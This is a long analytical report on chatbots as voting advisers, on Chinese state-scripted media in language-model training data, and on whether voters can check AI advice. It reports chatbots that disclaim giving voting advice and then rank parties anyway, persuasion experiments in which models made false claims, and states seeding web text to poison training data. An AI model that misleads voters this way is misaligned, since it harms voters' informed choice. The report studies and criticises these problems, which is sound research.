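Omissions are just as hard to notice. According to a blog post by the software company Beeble, the authority ran a second test for the municipal elections with five models, and under 1% of the advice named a specific local party. Such parties are a large force in Dutch town councils, but a voter who has never heard of the one in her town won't notice that it's missing from the answer.

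Heerma also wrote that AI voting aids remain unreliable even with very strict instructions, but the failures in a few towns don't establish such a general claim. He had spoken with the companies that offer language models, partly because of the October findings, and was examining whether the state could and should help to guarantee the quality of voting aids. He promised to return to this in his evaluation of the elections, which went to parliament on 2 July with his *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026). It is difficult for a minister to be neutral when his own party appears in the rankings. That doesn't seem to rule out a public role, though, since a German federal agency runs the Wahl-O-Mat and the courts can review its work.

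### Two hundred answers in Hungary

Liberties, a European civil rights organisation, ran a smaller test during the campaign for Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election. As Simon explains in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, the researchers took questions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice tool, and wrote five sets of beliefs, each matching one of the five parties in the race. They gave these to ChatGPT and Gemini. In one version they asked which party the user should vote for, and in the other they asked for a percentage match with every party. With ten runs of each combination, that makes

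5 profiles × 2 systems × 2 questions × 10 runs = 200 answers.

Both systems often failed to pick the right party, even though the profiles matched the parties exactly. They usually recognised the profile of Fidesz, the governing party, but often misclassified that of its main challenger, Tisza, or redirected it to another party. Tisza had become a serious force only in 2024, so the models had probably learned much less about it than about Fidesz. That would also fit the fact that Gemini rarely mentioned the new BSW in Germany, though JA21 again fits badly. Liberties doesn't claim that the errors affected the election, which Tisza won with a two-thirds majority, and is more worried about what they could do in a closer one.

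Identical prompts also sometimes produced very different advice. A party's percentage could change sharply between runs, and the list of parties varied. Unlike the Wahl-O-Mat, a chatbot can generate "78%" as it would any other text, without calculating it, and the voter cannot easily tell whether it did.

Ten runs can expose instability, but they are too few to rule it out. A chatbot that named a different party one time in ten would still give ten identical answers about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With only one profile per party, the study also can't show what advice a Tisza supporter would have received with slightly different views, or with the same views in other words. The Dutch authority's larger set of profiles gives firmer evidence of skew, while the Hungarian repetitions better show what happens when one voter asks twice.

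Simon also faults the answers for giving almost no attention to tactical voting, local contests or possible coalitions. Voting advice applications, the tools used for comparison, mostly leave these out too. The criticism is still reasonable for the question "Which party should I vote for?", especially in Hungary, where over half the seats come from single-member constituencies and a vote for a small party can easily be wasted. The risk of a wasted vote might also justify naming a larger party in reply to that question, but it would not justify a wrong percentage match.

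### Refusals that give way

ChatGPT and Gemini often opened by stating that they couldn't tell users how to vote or calculate exact matches, but then frequently ranked the parties or indicated which one suited the user best. Simon suspects that the careful opening makes the advice that follows seem more trustworthy. That is plausible, though the study didn't test how readers reacted. The Dutch authority also found that the measures companies had announced to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice often didn't work. Claude's exchange with Mia Taylor in Los Angeles followed the same pattern over several messages.

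One likely reason is that post-training rewards both caution about politics and giving people what they ask for. A request for percentages may not resemble the requests a model has learned to decline, even though the highest percentage identifies a party just as clearly.

Chatbots can refuse more firmly. In another Dutch test, described in IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for*, Microsoft's Copilot gave no voting advice because it isn't allowed to express a preference. ChatGPT recommended D66, citing the party's recent time in government, which is an odd reason to give a voter who wants a party that shares her views.

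Van der Burgt wants all chatbots to refuse to give voting advice, as they do when someone asks how to make an improvised weapon. The comparison seems overdrawn. Explaining what the parties propose is useful to voters, and a filter strict enough to catch every disguised request for a recommendation would probably block many of those explanations too. Jianlong Zhu, a doctoral researcher at Saarland University, suggested to Euronews that voters ask chatbots about parties but not for recommendations. That would remove the most direct form of steering, but a chatbot could still narrow a voter's choice by describing only three of fifteen parties when asked about housing.

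### American errors that an official page can settle

Tests in the United States have focused on facts about voting. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI summaries. The researchers asked each product common questions, taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions, about every candidate in 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on the first 151,872 answers.

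In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers contained a wrong or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. When the researchers asked in Spanish, 32% of voting questions produced a refusal, an error message or nothing, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

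Reporters at The Washington Post found similar faults when they had six chatbots write voter guides for addresses in every American county (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Among the more than 3,000 guides, one from ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist, and one from Claude wrongly listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many errors came from websites that appeared to have been written with AI.

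These are serious mistakes, but a voter can correct them. A man named Johnson, who had used AI to prepare his vote, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer, "I am not sure that everything was correct." If he doubted a registration deadline, he could quickly check it on his state's election website. The researchers could likewise calculate an error rate because each question had a correct answer.

The question "Which party should I vote for?" has no such set of correct answers. The Dutch authority and Liberties avoided this problem by inventing voters whose correct party they had fixed in advance, but this method works only for voters who agree with one party on everything. Most people agree with different parties on different issues, such as rent and immigration. For them, a tester can show that two chatbots give different advice, or that one chatbot gives inconsistent advice, but has to choose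 a theory of representation before calling any of the answers wrong.

Test conditions complicate the factual results too, particularly the ranking of products. Asking 150,000 questions requires automation, and an automated test doesn't always reach the same product that voters use in the app. The company's instructions may be missing, for instance, or web search may work differently. A company can therefore dispute the set-up after almost any bad result. Testers can weaken that objection by repeating a sample of their questions in the public app and publishing both sets of answers.

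### Sending voters to established tools

Liberties wants companies to withhold personalised voting advice unless it meets high standards of accuracy, transparency, consistency and accountability. Until then, it wants chatbots to direct voters to reliable local sources such as official election sites and trusted voting advice tools. This is one of the easier demands to enforce, since an outsider can count how often chatbots link to these sources.

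So far, chatbots don't provide such links often enough. The States United Democracy Center, an American organisation that works on election administration, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI and found that they sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. In that case, the right link is beyond dispute. To link to voting advice tools, the company would also have to decide which ones to trust, and some elections have none. Building a good tool for every Dutch town takes a lot of work, which may have left a gap for AI-built versions to fill.

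The people who most need help seldom use the established voting advice tools, and they might not follow a chatbot's link to them either. A referral doesn't help someone who is put off by 30 statements. To partly address this, Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has been helping to develop a chatbot that explains the statements and difficult terms to Dutch voters. Qualified researchers write its answers in advance, so the explanations can be checked, but the chatbot can't help with questions that nobody anticipated.

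### Independent audits

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that the public and policymakers need continuous monitoring to understand how AI affects politics and to have a say in it. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) had already shown that such monitoring is feasible by collecting about 16 million responses over the campaign. Chara Podimata of MIT, who co-wrote the study, told the news outlet Tech Brew that such research should become "a staple of every election happening in the US" (republished in Fortune, 2025).

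There is a strong case for repeating these tests because chatbots change while people are using them. Over its whole test, Innovating for the Public Good found that chatbots cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites. In October alone, they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as all social platforms combined. A single test in September would have given a misleading picture of what voters saw just before the election. Repeated tests can detect a shift like this, but they can't predict the effect of the next update, and the Dutch results from October 2025 may be a poor guide to the models available now.

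The Dutch authority and the American nonprofit each published its findings eight days before an election, which left companies little time to fix problems and voters little time to learn of them. Publishing earlier would help, but a company could then tune its model to the published questions without improving the rest of its advice. To prevent this, auditors would need to keep some profiles secret until after the vote and write new ones each time.

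An audit also needs someone with the power to act on it. The Dutch authority documented a large skew, but almost five months later the minister confirmed that no Dutch body could intervene against AI voting aids. Publicity puts some pressure on companies, and a small party can use the figures to show that chatbots rarely recommend it. A binding duty to respond to audit results would help the party more.

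Companies could make audits more informative by announcing updates during a campaign and keeping old versions available. Auditors could then run the same profiles on the versions before and after a change. They could also replace party names with neutral labels, as Peters and colleagues did, to see whether chatbots still directed CDA supporters to the PVV. Tracing that pattern to particular texts would require access to the training data.

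## Chinese state media in training data

The researchers who ran the tests in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary started from chatbots' answers and could only guess which texts had influenced them. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues started from articles that the Chinese government had written or selected. They searched for these articles in training data and examined whether such articles make a model's answers more favourable to that government. Their six studies are the strongest evidence so far that training texts a user never sees can shape a chatbot's political answers.

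China suits this kind of research because its government's control of the press leaves traces. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. Waight, Yuan and others had earlier identified about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably followed such scripts. The researchers added almost 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping. They call both sets of articles "state-coordinated media".

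### State phrasing in a public collection

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so the researchers started with CulturaX, a public collection of text in many languages. Its creators built it from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers often use for training. The Chinese part of CulturaX contains about 189 million documents.

To find copied text, the researchers compared five-word sequences. If no sequence occurs twice within a document, their measure comes to

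similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B).

If two documents had 100 sequences each and shared 20 of them, they scored 20/100 = 0.2, the threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked a sample by hand. Of the pairs just above the threshold, one judged that 86% involved copying and the other judged that 95% did.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the name, while documents about football or the weather stayed close to the average. A model trained on such a collection therefore learns about Xi Jinping from text with a much higher share of state phrasing than the overall 1.64%.

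Most of the matching documents shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, often on a page that also held unrelated material. Only 12% came from a known government or news site, and the ten web domains with the most matches included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The researchers' list of official sites was incomplete, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, a company that blocked every state news site it knew of would probably keep most of this text.

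One widely repeated comparison overstates how common Chinese state media is in training data. According to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), state-scripted news was 41 times as common in the training data as Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure counts state phrasing found anywhere on the web, but only counts Wikipedia pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for text from both sources in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12, which is still high because the two sets of source texts were similar in size.

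### Phrases that commercial models know by heart

OpenAI and Anthropic could have filtered these documents out before training. To find out whether they had, the researchers used a memorisation test, which works because models can sometimes reproduce text that appeared often in their training data. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words especially typical of state-coordinated media, and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave a model the first ten words of each phrase, set the temperature to zero so that it would produce the most likely continuation, and compared the result with the real ending.

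An inexact continuation could still count as memorised. The researchers counted how many characters they would have to add, delete or replace to turn one ending into the other, and divided that number by the length of the longer ending. A result below 0.4 counted as memorised. If the longer ending has 20 characters, that allows up to seven changes.

The five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, which was at least as high as their rates for the ordinary web phrases. These rates are higher than they sound, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate of 1% for an older, smaller model.

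The researchers tested whether official language is so formulaic that a model could guess a phrase's ending without having seen the phrase. They looked up how often each opening led to different endings in 9.5 million documents. Among the ordinary phrases, 44% had only one ending, compared with about 6% of the state phrases, so the state phrases were, if anything, harder to guess.

They also tried three-sentence passages chosen at random from articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The models reproduced 37 different passages closely enough to count. Some are weak evidence because they follow a template, such as telegrams of condolence. Others are stronger evidence. For example, Claude 3 Opus completed, almost word for word, a passage about training legal officials to be loyal to the party, the state, the people and the law.

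The models were therefore almost certainly trained on state-coordinated text, but the test can't establish how much there was or where it came from. It also can't show that the text affects answers to political questions, since a model may reproduce a slogan word for word and still describe the government critically.

### Adding scripted news to a small model

The researchers could not retrain a commercial model without the state texts, so they measured the effect on answers with Llama 2 13B, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

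- newspaper articles that followed a government script
- unscripted articles from the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

They then gave every version the same tuning in English so that it could answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. They used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each answer was more or less favourable to China than the original Llama's answer.

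After the model was trained on 6,400 scripted examples, GPT-4o rated its new answer as more favourable to the government than the original almost 80% of the time. If the training had made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. This measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much, but some changed a lot. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, with power concentrated in the central government. After training on 64,000 scripted examples, the model called China a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". The version trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the version trained on general web pages still called China autocratic.

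All three sets made answers about China more favourable, the scripted articles most of all. The effect was strongest in Chinese. It was also clear in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and weaker in English. The overall pattern was the same in a repeat with a newer Llama model.

The experiment probably overstates how much state media affects a commercial chatbot. Texts added late in training tend to have a stronger effect, and the researchers added the state texts after everything else except the tuning. In commercial training data, these texts are scattered among trillions of other words. The effect also shrank when the researchers did the later tuning in Chinese instead of English, so a company's post-training may well reduce it. The experiment does show that scripted news can shift a model's answers, and that a modest amount is enough in a small model trained on little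 other Chinese text.

### The same question in two languages

The researchers could not change how commercial models were trained, but they could check those models for the language pattern. If state texts affect these models, a question about China should get a more favourable answer in Chinese than in English.

They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, such as whether a given leader is a dictator or whether parliament represents the people. They then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants compared them without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. The assistants found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

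With a model as judge, the researchers could test more systems:

| Model | Answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Within each company's pair, the larger model had the larger gap, so greater capability did not remove it. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear preference on questions about the United States or Britain.

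Researchers' questions can be artificial, so the team repeated the test with 822 prompts that real users had typed into ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. All the models again answered more favourably in Chinese. In a sample of 98 real conversations about Chinese politics, 29 users wanted information or an opinion, and 46 wanted ChatGPT to write something, often an essay for school or a text for work. Some of those texts presumably end up online, where they can become training data for later models.

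### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the last of the six studies, the researchers looked beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, since the national media probably supply much of the text in such a language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country's leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English.

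The less free a country's press, the more answers in its own language tended to favour the country, compared with answers in English. For countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern largely held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for the comparison instead of English. It mostly disappeared when they asked about the United States instead of the home country.

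This is still a correlation. Countries with an unfree press differ from the others in many ways, and several of their languages, such as Turkmen and Tajik, have relatively little text online. A model may write blander, more polite answers in a language with little training data. The questions about the United States are evidence against this explanation, because the answers to them should have been bland too, but other differences between the countries could still explain the correlation.

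### Is Chinese text simply kinder to China?

The most serious rival explanation is that people writing in Chinese may view China more favorably than people writing in English do, whether or not the government tells them to. A model trained on text in both languages would then reflect an ordinary difference of opinion.

Three of the results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Scripted articles affected Llama more than either general Chinese text or unscripted articles on similar topics from the same controlled press. In the commercial models, answers in Chinese were not more favourable about every country. And if fondness for one's own country were enough, answers in Swedish should favour Sweden about as much as answers in Vietnamese favour Vietnam, but the size of the effect depended on press freedom.

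The rival explanation probably still accounts for part of the gap, because general Chinese web pages also made Llama more favourable to China. It is hard to say how much, since those pages don't represent free opinion either. The researchers removed documents that copied the state's wording, but they could not restore criticism that censors had deleted or that people never dared to write. Comparing the three sets of documents therefore isolates the effect of the scripts but does not measure the effect of censorship, which may be just as important.

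"More favourable" is a relative measure, so a gap between Chinese and English answers would appear whether the Chinese ones were too kind or the English ones too harsh. The researchers treat English as a reasonable baseline because it dominates the training data, which makes it convenient but not neutral.

Waight and colleagues write, "No single piece of evidence is decisive on its own." The public collection shows that state text is available for models to learn, the memorisation test shows that commercial models have learned some of it, and the Llama experiment shows that learning it can change answers. The language comparisons find the expected pattern in products people use. Nobody outside the companies could run the direct test, so the argument relies on several steps, each with a gap that another partly fills. In their Good Authority article for general readers, *State media control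 impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers attribute this difficulty to the opacity of commercial models. Together the studies make a convincing case that state media control influences the answers, but the size of the influence remains very uncertain.

### The repeat with newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, the companies had largely retired the models it covered. The team therefore repeated the main tests on models current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

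The pattern held. Messing (2026), one of the paper's authors, writes that every newer model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. (He counts 38 countries, apparently because the team's website plots China beside the other 37.)

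Messing also reports that the newer models memorised far more state phrases. This may be true, as larger models generally memorise more, but the team also changed the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the team told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The new scoring also counts a match if the ending appears anywhere in the output, so longer outputs have more chances to match. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within one model is more reliable, and in that comparison the models still memorised state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

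Refusals complicate the newer results too. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro declined 33.6% of the questions in the 37-country test in at least one of the two languages, while GPT-5.5 declined 2.5%. In the original paper, the team sent refusals to the judge like any other answer, and the refusals usually lost. The team now leaves those questions out. This gives a cleaner measure of slant in the answers, but DeepSeek's score rests on only about two-thirds of the questions, perhaps the less sensitive ones. The score also leaves out refusals, which can themselves protect a government.

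Comparing languages also fails to detect a slant that is the same in every language. Messing found DeepSeek overwhelmingly favourable to China in both Chinese and English, and in English it used official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy". This slant may come from DeepSeek's training texts, or from deliberate tuning by a company that answers to Chinese regulators, and the test can't distinguish between the two. An American company could remove the difference between languages by having its chatbot translate every question into English before answering. The state texts would remain in the training data, but outsiders would lose their best sign of the influence.

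### Writing for chatbots on purpose

The Chinese government presumably wrote its scripts for newspaper readers. The researchers have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence chatbots in the past, but they expect attempts in future. State outlets already have an advantage in getting into training data, because they don't depend on subscriptions and can leave their articles free for anyone to copy. Many independent newspapers use paywalls, and some are suing AI companies over the use of their work.

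Others think the attempts have begun. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. She wrote in 2025 that state-backed outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, often with the main purpose of "infecting the AI models with false claims".

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. Chatbots have cited its pages, but this is poor evidence that the network got into the models, as some observers concluded, because a chatbot with web search can cite a page it has only just fetched. Gaps in the available sources also seem to explain much of the problem. If hardly anyone else has written about an obscure rumour, a search for it will return the network's pages. Reliable outlets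 could then help a good deal by publishing on the subject, but this would not remove text a model had already absorbed in training.

### An answer without its source

When a chatbot fetches a page from the Pravda network, the user can at least see a link, but text absorbed in training comes without one. Brandon Stewart of Princeton University, a co-author of the paper, says in Princeton SPIA's article, "Large language models separate the message from the messenger". Someone who reads that China is a democracy on the website of Xinhua, the state news agency, knows who is making the claim and can discount it. A chatbot makes the same claim in the tone of a well-informed, disinterested expert. The researchers call this laundering because the message is repeated without any sign of where it came from.

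The company may not know the origin either. Once a script has passed from a newspaper to an app and then to a machine manufacturer's website, its web address no longer shows where it came from, which limits what a published list of websites could reveal. The researchers found the copies in CulturaX because they could search the full text and already had a collection of state articles to compare it with. To do the same for a commercial model, they would need access to its training data, which is public for only a few models.

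None of the six studies involved voting advice, and German or Dutch parties can't dictate articles to the national press. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they produce a lot of text, repeat the same wording, and use a language that is rare in the training data and mostly confined to one country. German parties meet these conditions poorly compared with a government that has many friendly outlets in a smaller language, such as Hungarian. However, the 37-country results are too coarse to show whether this affects how chatbots treat any particular party.

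Institutions other than authoritarian states can also influence models, and the influence isn't always harmful. In a smaller test, the researchers found signs that public health agencies shape what models say about vaccination schedules, which is probably welcome when the agency's advice is good. Similarly, a party with a large press office and free, repetitive web pages might have somewhat more influence on models than one whose ideas appear mainly in paywalled newspapers. A voter would have no way to tell that the advice they received had been shaped like this.

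## Why it matters in a democracy whether citizens can check the advice they get

A voter who gets good advice from a chatbot may not seem to lose anything by being unable to check it. Philosophers who think she does often start from epistemic agency, a person's ability to form, hold and revise beliefs by their own judgement. Their work suggests an argument in four steps:

1. Citizens govern themselves only if they can weigh and challenge the reasons behind their political choices.
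2. To challenge advice, they need access to its assumptions, such as where it places each party and how it weighs rent against immigration.
3. Chatbots withhold many of these assumptions.
4. A few chatbots serve millions of people, so the same hidden assumption can affect a great many votes at once.

If all four are true, widespread reliance on chatbots for voting advice weakens self-government even when most of the advice is good.

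### Control over beliefs

A citizen brainwashed by a regime can still vote, but she has no control over the beliefs her vote expresses. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, uses this case in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (2022) to argue that political agency depends on epistemic agency. He thinks this holds both in democracies that ask citizens only to vote and in those that expect them to debate and take part in decisions.

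Coeckelbergh's later work argues that AI can make beliefs harder to question without brainwashing anyone. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025) describes a fictional woman, Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and wants to give up the beliefs she learned there. No algorithm prevents her, but if what she sees online keeps confirming the old beliefs, changing them takes more effort than keeping them. Similarly, a voter is free to question a chatbot's recommendation, but accepting it takes less effort. In *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (2025), Coeckelbergh adds that language models produce text that sounds convincing whether or not it is true, which gives users little encouragement to check.

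People with a minimal view of democracy can reject this starting point. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, whom Coeckelbergh discusses, thought voters only had to choose between competing elites, which takes little knowledge. On his view, it would still matter if a chatbot led a Christian Democrat to vote for the PVV, because her vote would not express her preference. But a more accurate chatbot would fix that, whether or not anyone could check its advice.

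Kurtulmus (2020), in *The Epistemic Basic Structure*, reaches a similar position from John Rawls's theory of justice. He argues that the institutions that shape what people can find out, such as universities, the media and search engines, must serve all citizens fairly and reliably. He thinks justice demands an equal opportunity to acquire knowledge, so someone who ignored a chance to learn something has no grounds for complaint. This applies to a voter who never looks up the Wahl-O-Mat's scoring rule, but not to one who asks Gemini which party to vote for, because Gemini has no rule to look up.

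### Access to the assumptions

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that secrecy is a problem even when nobody misuses it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he imagines a town where a computer appoints 100 litter constables at random, in secret and with no record kept. When one of them orders a resident to pick up litter, nobody can establish that the constable has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any. In Lazar's view, people with power over others must let them find out whether they are using it properly. For AI systems, he thinks this includes revealing the training data, so that people can judge whether it is appropriate evidence for the decision.

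However, the duty to explain is probably weaker for a chatbot that recommends a party than for a tax office, because the chatbot gives no orders and the voter can ignore it. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) argues that power can also work by shaping which options people have. Lazar imagines a virtual world, Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there has to obey a law, but we would still ask what gave the designers the right to decide. Voting advice is far less restrictive, because the voter can still choose anyone on the ballot.

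Lazar argues that where little is at stake for each person but a lot in total, explaining the whole system is more urgent than explaining single decisions. Voting advice fits this description, since one vote hardly ever decides an election but a tendency across a million votes might. He adds that companies that align their models with human values address only what the models do, and neglect how the companies make these choices and who authorised them.

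Since voters can look up the facts in a recommendation, the argument applies mainly to the hidden selection and weighing behind it.

### One assumption, many votes

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) discuss how scale affects bias in AI summaries of public consultations. People who write such summaries have biases too, but each can read only so much, so their biases are likely to cancel out over many cases. If a single model summarises everything, its bias affects every summary.

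Suppose a million voters consult 1,000 advisers, with 1,000 voters each, and that a typical adviser wrongly steers 2% of them, or 20 people, towards either Party A or Party B. If the advisers lean independently of one another, most of the errors cancel out, leaving a typical net shift of

√1,000 × 20 ≈ 630 votes.

A single system with the same 2% lean would shift 20,000 votes, about thirty times the typical net shift from independent advisers. But real advisers aren't independent, since they read the same newspapers and talk to each other. If the correlation between any two advisers' leanings is 0.1, their typical net shift rises to about 6,400 votes. The single system's shift is still about three times as large.

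When Atkinson and Saproza repeated their test of Gemini, the changes for individual voters largely cancelled out, but the additional recommendations for the AfD remained.

Fairly few people take voting advice from chatbots. If the 4.5% in the British survey by Yousefi and colleagues holds for all adults, over two million people have used AI to help decide a vote, and they are spread across several products. Most political use is more routine. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing account for 89.5% of what users typed in political conversations, often about matters such as state services, taxes and courts. A hidden assumption can also affect a summary of a tax law. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* quotes Lazar as saying that "never before have so many people been subject to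 so much private authority", but for voting advice this is still more a prediction than a description of the present.

### How far a conversation can move opinions

Hidden assumptions matter more if chatbots can change people's minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers told the models to persuade the participants. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

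The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for reading a 200-word message it wrote. Between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

Training that the public can't inspect may affect how persuasive a chatbot is. Researchers compared two versions of GPT-4o that they believe were the same size and differed only in OpenAI's post-training, which the company keeps private. One version persuaded people by 3.5 points more than the other. By comparison, the researchers estimate that training a model with ten times the computing power would add only 1.6 points. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models'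 claims and found that the post-training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Companies don't normally tell their chatbots to change users' political views, so these figures show what the models can do rather than what they usually do. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, a hidden instruction to argue for one side did not change which facts people believed. The two results are compatible because Luettgau and colleagues measured belief in true and false statements, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions. Someone can learn accurate facts about immigration and also change their mind about how much of it there should be.

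Preferences can also shift shortly before an election. heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* describes experiments in the United States, Britain and Poland in which short conversations in some cases changed preferences by 10 percentage points. In a related study in Nature, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the models persuaded people mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of which were false. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

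An experiment by Fisher and colleagues (2025), which Peters and colleagues cite as evidence of steering, is closer to the case of a slanted adviser. Participants worked on political tasks with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, and those given a slanted model tended to move towards its slant even when it went against their own party. A slant researchers create on purpose is probably stronger than one a company leaves in by accident, but the result suggests people don't reliably resist slanted advice.

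### Newspapers, friends and experts are opaque too

If a neighbour who follows politics recommends Party A, the voter can't trace which articles formed the neighbour's view either, and the reasons he gives may not be the real ones. People have always relied on testimony, believing things because someone told them, and they could hardly vote sensibly without it.

Coeckelbergh discusses the philosopher Freiman's proposal to class what people learn from chatbots as "technology-based belief" rather than testimony, because the source isn't a person. That makes a practical difference, though the new label doesn't settle much. A voter who takes advice from a neighbour may know that he is a landlord, remember when he was last wrong, and tell him so if he misleads her. Lazar and Manuali similarly point out that a model can't answer for its errors as human summarisers can.

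Newspapers also differ from chatbots in that every reader sees the same editorial. If it favours Party A, Party B can quote it and reply the next day. When a chatbot recommends Party A, it does so in private and in different words each time, so Party B usually doesn't learn what it needs to answer. Kurtulmus has the same worry about campaigns that send each voter a tailored message, because these messages replace a debate that everyone can follow.

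This reply describes newspapers at their best. Many readers don't know who owns their paper, and a dominant broadcaster can repeat one slant to millions. Search engines don't publish their full ranking rules either, and Kurtulmus cites experiments in which altering the ranking changed undecided voters' preferences. The companies behind chatbots can also answer for their products, in court or in the press, even if the models can't. Chatbots therefore differ from other advisers more in combining opacity with private answers and enormous reach than in opacity alone, and search engines with AI summaries share much of that combination.

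### Trusting a good track record

People take medicines they don't understand because trials have shown that the medicines work. A chatbot that reliably gave good advice might deserve the same trust. Kurtulmus's theory partly supports this, since he counts any true belief as knowledge, whether or not the person can justify it.

It is hard to track how often a chatbot gives good political advice. People can check a weather forecast the next day, but a voter whom a chatbot has sent to the wrong party may never find out, and tests with invented voters only partly make up for that. Any record also applies only to the version of the chatbot that produced it, and an AI company, unlike a drug company, can change its product overnight, even in the middle of a campaign.

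A high average score can also hide important failures. In the German results of Peters and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.8% overall, GPT-5.4 scored 91.3% and Qwen3.6 Flash scored 86.6%. The models scored highest on impartiality, at 98%. Yet they tended to tone down the parties' language, GPT-5.4 most of all, so a voter could learn a radical party's position correctly and still think the party was moderate.

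Lazar denies that competence alone gives anyone a right to hold power, so even a perfect record of advice would not satisfy him. His argument is convincing for a government, but less so for an adviser whom people choose freely and can drop at any time.

Answers about registration deadlines are either right or wrong, so a long record of independent tests would justify trusting them without any insight into the model. For party advice, testers could partly justify trust by using secret voter profiles and retesting after every update. Voters would then be relying on someone else's checks, so a good track record is better seen as one way to meet the demand for verifiability than as a reason to drop it.

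### Looking up single claims

If a voter can look up each claim in a chatbot's answer, she may not need to know how the model produced it.

True claims can still mislead if they are badly selected. Kurtulmus describes how powerful actors can mislead the public without directly lying, by funding and publicising the evidence that suits them. A chatbot that leaves out some political parties can have the same effect, even if nobody intended it.

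Looking things up also takes time. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models made about five checkable claims per conversation. At three minutes per claim, checking them would take about 15 minutes, longer than the average conversation. Coeckelbergh cites the philosopher Lynch, who thinks search engines have already accustomed people to "Google-knowing", picking up information quickly and passively without working out how it fits together. Citations make checking easier, but users still have to open them.

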